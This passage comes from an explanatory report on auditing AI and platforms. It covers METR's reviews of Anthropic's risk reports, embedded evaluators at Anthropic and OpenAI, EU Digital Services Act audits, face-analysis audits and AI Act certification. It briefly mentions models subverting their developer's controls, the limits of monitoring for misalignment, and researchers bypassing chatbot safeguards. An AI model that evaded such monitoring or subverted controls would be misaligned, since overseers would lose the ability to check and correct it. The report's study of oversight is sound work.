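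The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

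So METR endorsed the rating but rejected much of the reasoning behind it, and a headline about "low risk" would leave out that disagreement. Limited ability is also the reason that will stop applying soonest, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. When the review appeared on 20 October, the company already had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which would have needed its own assessment.

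As an audit, this review ranks low on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The reviewers did no interviews or tests for it, and they would have had trouble noticing if the internal report had left something out. Still, they changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring after reading one confidential document, which gave them information that readers of the public report could not have learned from it.

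In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected the public report to change in the ways its updated review anticipated.

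METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the equivalent section of the August report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. These findings are uncomfortable for METR to publish about a company that controls its access, so they count against the suspicion that METR merely approves what it sees. They cannot show whether a tougher reviewer would have found more.

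### A closer look that outsiders cannot check

METR's next assessment went much deeper, examining how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The pace matters to people outside the company because, if models help build better models, new dangers could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

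METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from an index of benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

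METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the published report a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but have to take METR's judgement on trust.

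On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a reply dated 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

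Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing the material but saw no reason why the committee could not read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated grounds make his argument hard to rebut, since a committee that keeps a document secret does not help a competitor, though the company could still worry about leaks. If it keeps refusing, the only outsiders known to have weighed the full evidence will be those to whom Anthropic gave access.

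### The terms on which evaluators enter

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but the two companies then offered different things.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would receive company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. The table compares the arrangement at Anthropic with two of the four arrangements at OpenAI.

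| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of an Anthropic risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
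| Redaction | In narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, on request, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

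OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. In return, its evaluators have kept the right to explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it requests and what OpenAI declines. METR is also allowed to say whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot was due to begin in early December, with OpenAI vetting the staff who take part. The most damaging of the pilot's terms is the ban on publishing results about internal models, because outsiders know least about a model in the weeks or months before its release. However, Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which, unlike the public, can question managers.

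Some researchers were disappointed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

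Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made on 12 September. The assignments are substantial. For example, METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

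Goodfire is less clearly an auditor. Its specialists in the inner workings of models will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that looked to Mowshowitz much like contract work. If he is right, the work is closer to first-party review in the ISO/IEC sense than to a third-party audit.

Anthropic's terms are better as written, but they were not tested in the November report because that assessment began before the October announcement and Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information. It is unclear whether the narrower categories would have let METR publish the missing evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have weaker rights to publish.

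Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two groups are similar in where they work and what they can read, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

### What developers have promised or must do

Companies decide most of these terms for themselves because few laws set them. In a voluntary accord reached at the White House on 29 September 2026, developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, with deadlines in December for hiring them. OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, which suggests how little the accord requires compared with what Altman had promised two weeks earlier.

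The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models in addition to running their own tests. Signatories may skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

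That second exception is realistic while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the incentive to find or train more of them. Its effect depends largely on how closely a regulator checks the developer's search for evaluators. The code mainly calls for evaluations of models, so a developer could satisfy this part without letting anyone examine how managers make safety decisions.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an audit every year. California regulates auditors but doesn't make developers hire one, and Virginia has so far only ordered a study. A legal duty prevents developers from refusing every auditor, but it doesn't by itself stop them from influencing who audits them and what the auditors see. The plants in Gujarat kept that influence even under a court order.

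A yearly cycle is also slow for this industry. METR published evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and of Mythos 5.1 in September, less than three months apart. An annual audit could examine how a company makes decisions, which changes slowly, but its findings about a particular model might be out of date before the next audit was due. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, reviews after major releases are meant to fill that gap.

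### How much the audits can be trusted

Developers can legitimately keep some information secret, but unless someone independent reads it, the public has only the company's word. METR's independent reviews added to what the public knew by revealing doubts about Anthropic's monitoring and the possibility that its models had crossed a threshold. NPR reports that the finding on faster research prompted calls for new regulation.

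Auditors, though, are struggling to keep their methods up to date with the models. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. It could not set that limit because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research over several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

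Three months later, METR (2026) relied even more heavily on the company's evidence when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Its main sources were background trends and what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

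This trend makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. When outside auditors' own tests can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, they have to rely on the developer's records and staff. Wider access then becomes more valuable to them, which makes them more dependent on the goodwill of the company that grants it.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the detailed study of Anthropic occupied fewer than three full-time staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture also helps other organisations deploy AI, so it has more reason than a non-profit evaluator to want developers to look trustworthy. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards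 yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

These conditions create a real danger of false reassurance. An investor who hears that outside experts work inside a company may assume that those experts have approved its models. METR's reviews are more careful than that, but their qualifications run to several pages, and a headline may report only the word "low". Stating the assurance level and the main reason next to the conclusion would help. For the October review, an accurate label would have been something like "low, for models of July 2026, because they are not yet capable enough".

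Nobody in these arrangements has the power to act on a bad result. METR can report that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early-warning threshold, and a parliamentary committee can ask why, but neither can make the company stop training the next model.

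## Getting from audit findings to repairs

Suppose the auditor of the benefits office's fraud tool tests 300 honest claims and the tool flags 12 of them, or 4%, when the criterion allows fewer than 1 in 100. Turning that finding into a repair usually takes six steps:

1. The auditee reads a draft and corrects factual errors. The vendor might show that two of the 12 claims were fraudulent after all. Trouble starts when it disputes the conclusion as well and the auditor softens the wording to keep a client. It helps to set a short deadline and print the vendor's objections beside the finding.
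2. The auditor grades each finding by how much harm it does, to how many people, and how easily they can recover. Lost rent money should outrank a missing signature. An auditor who merges everything into one overall verdict can bury a serious finding among trivial ones.
3. Somebody publishes the findings. If the auditee controls publication, it may hold back bad results, as some New York employers apparently did.
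4. The auditee writes a repair plan. A useful plan names a person, a date and a result that others can check, and protects claimants in the meantime, perhaps by having a caseworker approve every suspension. Weak plans promise activity, such as "reviewing" the model.
5. The auditor repeats the test on new claims, because the vendor may have tuned the tool to the old ones.
6. Somebody with power over the auditee acts if the repair is late or does not work. Often nobody has that power, or the body that has it never reads the report.

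Repeat tests also tend to be too small. A repaired tool that still wrongly flags 4% of honest claims has about a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of flagging none of 50 new ones, so a test of that size may wrongly reassure the office. The auditor needs about 75 honest claims with no false flags to show that the rate has fallen below 4%, and about 300 to show that it meets the criterion. Checking this repair therefore takes at least as many claims as finding the fault did, and more if the repaired tool makes even one mistake.

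### Naming companies in public

The best-known evidence that audits lead to repairs concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made most of their errors on darker-skinned women, and the researchers named the companies when they published the results.

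In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported an August 2018 repeat of the test. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (comparison) | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (comparison) | not tested | 22.5% |

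All three named companies had released new versions by the second test, and their error rates had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos were still making errors at about the rates where the named companies had started. Public naming probably contributed, but the design can't show how much. The usual estimate compares two changes:

effect of naming = (after − before, named companies) − (after − before, comparison companies)

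IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 points, but nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the change in their error rates over the same period is unknown. If Amazon's had fallen from 49% to 31%, then by this comparison, none of IBM's improvement would be due to being named. The comparison also covered only five companies, and the researchers had not assigned them to the two groups at random. Both tests used the same set of faces, so a company could have tuned its product to them.

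A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), repeated part of the result. It included Amazon, which had updated its product after Raji and Buolamwini's paper publicly named it too. Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing a person's sex, a task on which both had faced a public audit, and larger gaps on other tasks. The researchers concluded that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks the audits cover. Likewise, a vendor that reads a published finding about seasonal workers might fix the fraud tool for them but leave it flagging people who have recently moved house.

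*Saving Face* also questions whether making a product more accurate is always the right repair. Some products may not deserve the investment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Twitter, which used an AI system to crop pictures in its feed. After outside researchers and the company's own team confirmed that the system favoured white faces, Twitter stopped using it for most previews. This was a complete fix, and an easy one because Twitter's business did not depend on cropping pictures.

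Most audits have less effect than these. Birhane and colleagues, who found that few academic audits led to a recall or a redesign, link success to an audit's design, its methods and the institutions around it. The face audits had advantages in all three areas. They named a few companies, produced a number that anybody could understand, and covered products that the companies could update within months. Press coverage then put pressure on the companies to act. Bad publicity is less of a threat to a benefits office with a monopoly than to a company with competitors.

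### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires follow-up. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the text from the Council of the European Union, these companies must assess "systemic risks" every year, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children, and take effective measures against them. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that in August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Roblox and Reddit to the services covered by these rules.

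Each of these services must also have an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) lays down how the auditor should work. The platform chooses and hires the auditor, after checking its independence and expertise. The two sign an agreement that includes a procedure for settling disputes, and they attach it to the audit report, so regulators can see the terms. The platform must open its data, systems, staff and premises to the auditor. For each legal duty, the auditor then reaches one of three conclusions:

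- "positive", if the platform complies
- "positive with comments", if it complies but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements
- "negative", if it does not comply

An auditor who lacks evidence may also decline to reach a conclusion. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than positive, the report includes recommendations, and the platform has a month to respond with an "audit implementation report". In it, the platform must explain what it will do, or justify refusing and describe what it has done instead. The platform sends everything to the regulators and must publish the reports within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information from the public versions. The next year's audit starts from where the last one stopped, so it can serve as the repeat test.

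The weak point is that the auditor bases the criteria on benchmarks the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark is poor, under the rules the auditor should give a "positive with comments" opinion, not a "negative" one. A platform that sets itself a low benchmark can therefore pass, with a recommendation to raise it.

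A negative audit conclusion does not by itself trigger a penalty. The Commission describes the audits as one source of information among several. According to Peers, the Commission can demand information, open an investigation, publish preliminary findings, and finally order changes and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, and one that defies a decision faces further penalties for each day of delay.

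For newly listed services, the audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies them, and the auditor must finish within a year of that date. ChatGPT's first audit should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027.

### How auditors tested the platforms' algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four published reports, about 180 pages in all, from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. The study compared how the auditors had checked three duties that depend on algorithms.

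| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing a setting | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported validating how YouTube sorts minors from adults, without accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Left age checks unexamined because the Commission was investigating |
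| Use no sensitive data, such as health, to target ads | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made another party responsible for the data | Checked that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

The auditors turned the same legal duty into different questions, so the platforms' results are not comparable. A setting can be easy to find but have no effect. None of the three checks on sensitive data would catch an advertiser who reaches people with kidney disease by choosing an innocent-looking interest that those people share.

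Companies also seem to get worse results when their auditors are candid about gaps in the evidence. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not establish something, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims without figures. If this pattern is general, auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason not to mention such gaps.

Part of the problem is that the auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These suit an approval process that stays the same until somebody changes it, but a recommender system keeps learning from its users. Platforms' own explanations can't safely replace testing either. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok told accounts that it was showing them 34% of the videos because they had "commented on similar videos", although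 those accounts had never commented on anything.

The study covers four of the 19 services in the first round. The researchers had only the public versions of the reports, and EY's missing accuracy figures may be in a confidential annex. They also work on the method they recommend instead, in which auditors run simulated users on the live platform and record what the platform shows those users.

To check the ban on profiled ads, for instance, the auditors would create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and accounts for users aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. The accounts would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditors would count the ads that matched each account's interests. If the minors did not see significantly fewer of these ads than the adults, the auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

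Testing real behaviour is better than reading contracts, but this pass mark can fail a compliant platform and pass one that breaks the law. A platform that profiled nobody would fail because it would show minors and adults equally few matching ads. A platform that profiled minors half as often as adults could pass, although the law forbids showing profiled ads to known minors at all. An auditor would do better to compare minors who have different interests. If those interested in gaming see more gaming ads than those interested in fitness, even beside identical videos, they are being profiled.

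### What changed in later rounds

The second round, in 2025, had better results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

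The overall opinions hardly changed because a platform has dozens of duties, and failing one or two is generally enough for a negative verdict. The conclusions on single duties are more informative, since an overall grade that nearly every platform fails gives managers little to aim for and readers little to compare. Negative conclusions about public advertisement archives fell from roughly 63% to 19%, and those about recommender systems disappeared. But negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to appeal.

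It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from repairs. Some platforms clearly made changes, such as no longer showing any advertisements to minors. In other cases, platforms may have improved their paperwork, or auditors may have changed what they looked for. In one year, Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative conclusion to having the largest share of them. KPMG, one of the firms that sell these audits, writes that there is little evidence that platforms' fixes to their systems for handling illegal content will last. Nobody has rechecked a sample of the audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

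Some of the third round's reports had appeared by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines to assess how well they protect children. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors can use them as a standard that the platform did not write.

Pornhub's case shows both the value and the limits of such a yardstick. The company again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. An auditor can therefore stand by a negative finding against the platform that pays it, but the platform can still leave the problem unrepaired.

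### When the Commission steps in

According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information and had opened 15 investigations based on the answers. Three had finished, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine for X in December 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* attributes the fine to poor transparency about advertising and a verification badge that misled users. In 2026 the Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million and then its competitor AliExpress €550 million, which Corder (2026) describes as the largest fine yet under the DSA.

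There is little sign that audits led to these penalties. In the second round, X's auditor did not reach a negative conclusion on any single duty. It gave a negative overall opinion only because the Commission had so many investigations open. The Commission fined X at about the time that audit came out, partly over faults in X's advertisement archive. The fine may concern an earlier period than the audit, so the two findings need not contradict each other, but anybody who relied on the audit's conclusions on individual duties would not have expected the fine.

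The auditors of Facebook and Instagram issued no overall opinion, again because of the open investigations. The Commission had wanted audits to give it an early view of whether platforms comply, but these auditors were waiting for the Commission to finish investigating.

The AliExpress case is an example of follow-up run by a regulator. In 2025 the company made binding commitments, including on tracing its sellers and giving researchers access to public data. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that an independent monitoring trustee checks these commitments and reports to the Commission every year, and that breaking one breaches the DSA. The Commission also published preliminary findings that year that AliExpress had misjudged the risk of illegal products on its site. The Dutch regulator ACM writes that the company took no appropriate measures in response, and the fine followed in July 2026.

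The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) attributes the fine to the company's poor risk assessment and ineffective safeguards, and does not mention an audit. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit an action plan. A board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission another month to decide and set a deadline for the repairs. If the company fails again, it may have to pay further penalties until it complies. Unlike the voluntary arrangements, this procedure includes an action plan, a review by national regulators and possible penalties for delay. It is also slow, since more than a year passed between the preliminary findings and the action plan.

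### Flaws that outsiders find

Users and researchers come across many faults between audits. Software companies have long had a routine for security flaws found this way. An outsider reports the flaw privately, the company gets a set time to fix it, and the outsider then publishes it. Some companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, for these reports.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI lags far behind and propose three changes for general-purpose systems:

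- **A standard report.** Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and use a common form covering such things as the version of the system and how to reproduce the flaw. Companies could then sort the serious reports from the rest.
- **A disclosure programme with legal protection.** Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules.
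- **Shared channels.** A central body would pass each report to everybody it concerns, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

The protection matters because developers' terms of use often forbid the kind of testing that uncovers flaws. A researcher who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards to show that they are weak may lose her account or be threatened with legal action. This kind of promise, called a safe harbour, removes much of that risk. But it binds only the company that makes it, so a public prosecutor could still bring charges. The company also usually decides who acted in good faith, which creates a conflict of interest when the report embarrasses it. A law could solve both problems, though lawmakers would have to stop attackers from posing as researchers.

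The EU has instead started with access to data. Compact explains that, under rules the Commission adopted in July 2025, researchers at recognised institutions who meet strict criteria can apply for the largest platforms' non-public data. Journalists and ordinary users without such an affiliation have to rely on public data. For the fraud tool, the most useful reports might come from an advice centre that sees the same wrongful suspension every week. The centre would need a reporting form, a named person in the benefits office who must respond, and a date from which it may go public.

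### Publishing in full or reporting in confidence

Publication put pressure on the face-analysis companies, which had no legal duty to change anything. Publishing audits also lets outsiders check the auditors. Solarova and colleagues could not have found the differences between EY's and KPMG's methods if the reports had gone only to the Commission.

Publishing a full audit report may expose personal records, trade secrets or instructions for beating the system. Auditees who expect every document to be published will show the auditor less. Publication can also deter companies from looking for faults, because a company that knows about a problem is easier to sue. A confidential report avoids much of this, and a regulator who reads it can ask follow-up questions that the public cannot.

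But confidentiality only works if the regulator uses what it reads, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Regulators may also become protective of companies' secrets. Agence Europe reports that the Commission refused to release X's risk assessment, including the parts that X had blacked out in the version it published. In May 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year and a half, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that this was maladministration. The Commission had presumed that the document should stay secret without assessing what harm disclosing that particular document would do.

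The DSA's compromise of giving regulators everything and the public an edited version is sensible in principle, but its success depends on what the editing removes. Readers of the YouTube audit cannot tell whether EY measured the accuracy of the age checks and left the figure out of the public version, or never measured it. Frontier developers' rights to redact outside evaluators' work create the same problem. Published reports can also be too long and legalistic for most people to use. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library so that AI assistants could find passages in them, but searches can still miss relevant text that uses different words.

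An audit report can nearly always disclose the size of an error, how the auditor measured it, how serious it is, what the auditee has promised and whether the repeat test succeeded, because an attacker learns little from these. Details that would help someone exploit a flaw can stay confidential until the flaw is repaired, and personal records can stay confidential permanently. The benefits office could therefore publish the 4% false-alarm rate and the date of the next test immediately, while withholding the income patterns that the tool fails to recognise as fraud.

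## Setting up and running a certification scheme

A hospital that relies on a certificate when buying software needs to know what the certifier examined. The certificate may cover how a company is run, the ethical properties of one system, or whether a product complies with the law. It may also cover a person's training, in which case it shows what that person knew at the time of the exam but is not evidence about the systems they later build.

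Suppose a company sells software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by how urgently they need care. It could seek each of the first three kinds of result, each from a different scheme.

### The steps from standard to withdrawal

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC (2025) later added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate goes through a sequence that many other schemes share in outline:

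1. A standards body writes the requirements. In this case, a joint ISO and IEC committee on AI wrote both standards.
2. An accreditation body checks the certifier. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that a certifier accredited only for management systems is not thereby competent to assess technical ones. All four work for the German accreditation body.
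3. The company applies and agrees with the certifier what the certificate will cover. The agreed scope might leave out the team that builds the triage tool, so a hospital should read it. The certifier also works out how long the audit will take. In the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO/IEC tied this to the number of people who work on AI, with adjustments for other factors. The adjustments matter because a five-person firm can make a dangerous product.
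4. The auditors review documents, such as the company's AI policy and its risk assessments.
5. They visit the company, or connect remotely, to check that staff do what the documents describe. In a product scheme, the certifier would also test the product.
6. The certifier decides whether to grant the certificate. Somebody from outside the audit team should make this decision, because auditors who have spent weeks with a company may be reluctant to refuse it.
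7. The certifier carries out surveillance audits while the certificate is valid and a fuller one before renewing it. It can also order a special audit.
8. If the company stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. The company can appeal, and the certifier must also have a procedure for complaints. For a patient who thinks the tool failed her, a complaint may be the only way into the process.

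### What a patient could learn from each result

The table assumes that the triage company obtains all three results and that a notified body (an outside assessor designated by an EU member state) handles the legal one.

| Result | What a patient could conclude | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier found that the company had a working system for managing AI, within the stated scope | Whether the tool ranks patients correctly |
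| IEEE CertifAIEd certificate | An assessor found that this tool met IEEE's ethical criteria | Whether the tool is clinically accurate, or legal to sell |
| Conformity with the EU AI Act | An outside assessor examined the company's quality management and the tool's documentation and found that they met the Act's requirements | How often the tool makes mistakes in her hospital, and whether staff correct them |

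ISO/IEC 42001 provides the least information about the tool itself because it covers the organisation's AI management system. ISO/IEC defines this as the means by which an organisation sets policies and objectives and establishes processes to achieve them. The company therefore sets many of its own goals, much as large online platforms choose the benchmarks for their yearly audits. A certifier that wants to certify the tool itself has to run a product scheme, but it can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating checks.

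CertifAIEd is a voluntary scheme from IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Its criteria cover accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy. A patient could therefore use an assessment, but not the management certificate, to learn something about whether the tool disadvantages a particular group. The assessment applies only to the version of the tool the assessor saw.

Under the AI Act, a company may not sell a high-risk tool until the tool has passed a conformity assessment. The company then puts the CE mark on it and, if a notified body took part in the assessment, adds that body's number. But Jacobs and colleagues warn that a product that has been through the assessment may still not meet some mandatory safety requirements, and that the mark does not protect its maker from liability.

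### The AI Act's two routes

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, either assesses its own work or applies to a notified body for an assessment. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

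| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, whose provider fully applies the EU's official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Systems for the Act's other listed uses, including education, employment and law enforcement | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |
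| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Nobody under the AI Act itself, because the EU is writing equivalent rules into the laws on those products |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

Most of the listed uses therefore get no outside assessment. New York requires an independent audit of many hiring tools, but in the EU the makers of the same tools would assess them themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, then examines its technical documentation to check whether the system does too. This leads to a declaration by the provider rather than a certification. The Commission can extend the notified-body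 route to these uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Emergency patient triage is one of the listed uses, and if only that category applied, the company would assess its own tool. But triage software that informs treatment decisions will usually also be a medical device, and European law generally requires a notified body to assess such software. Under the 2026 amendments, a system in both categories follows the medical device procedure, so the triage tool goes to a notified body.

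The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes what a notified body does under the AI Act. The body first assesses the company's quality management and then the tool's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the company's training and testing data. It can demand further tests, and it must run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the trained model only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable means has proved insufficient. If the training data fail to meet the requirements, the company must retrain the model before applying again.

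Medical devices follow their own procedure, but the amended Act adds most of these checks to it. Jacobs and colleagues had feared a gap in the checks. The original Act let some products through without a review of quality management, and the Commission's proposed amendment would have let others through without a test of the AI system. The final text requires both the review and the test.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product. The provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Providers can appeal. If the notified body itself loses its designation, the national authority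 must assess how this affects the certificates it issued, according to the Future of Life Institute.

As in Gujarat, the company chooses the outside body that examines it. It must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which limits shopping around. The 2026 amendments remove the choice in a few cases, mainly biometric systems from companies that also built the underlying general-purpose model, or systems inside the largest online platforms. In these cases the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, but the provider still pays.

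The procedure does not apply to some products. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product requires outside assessment, and Jacobs and colleagues object that many of those laws predate the use of AI. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no outside assessment even when the risk is high. An AI safety component in such a device can therefore avoid the Act's high-risk requirements, unless the Act separately lists its use as high-risk.

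### When the rules take effect

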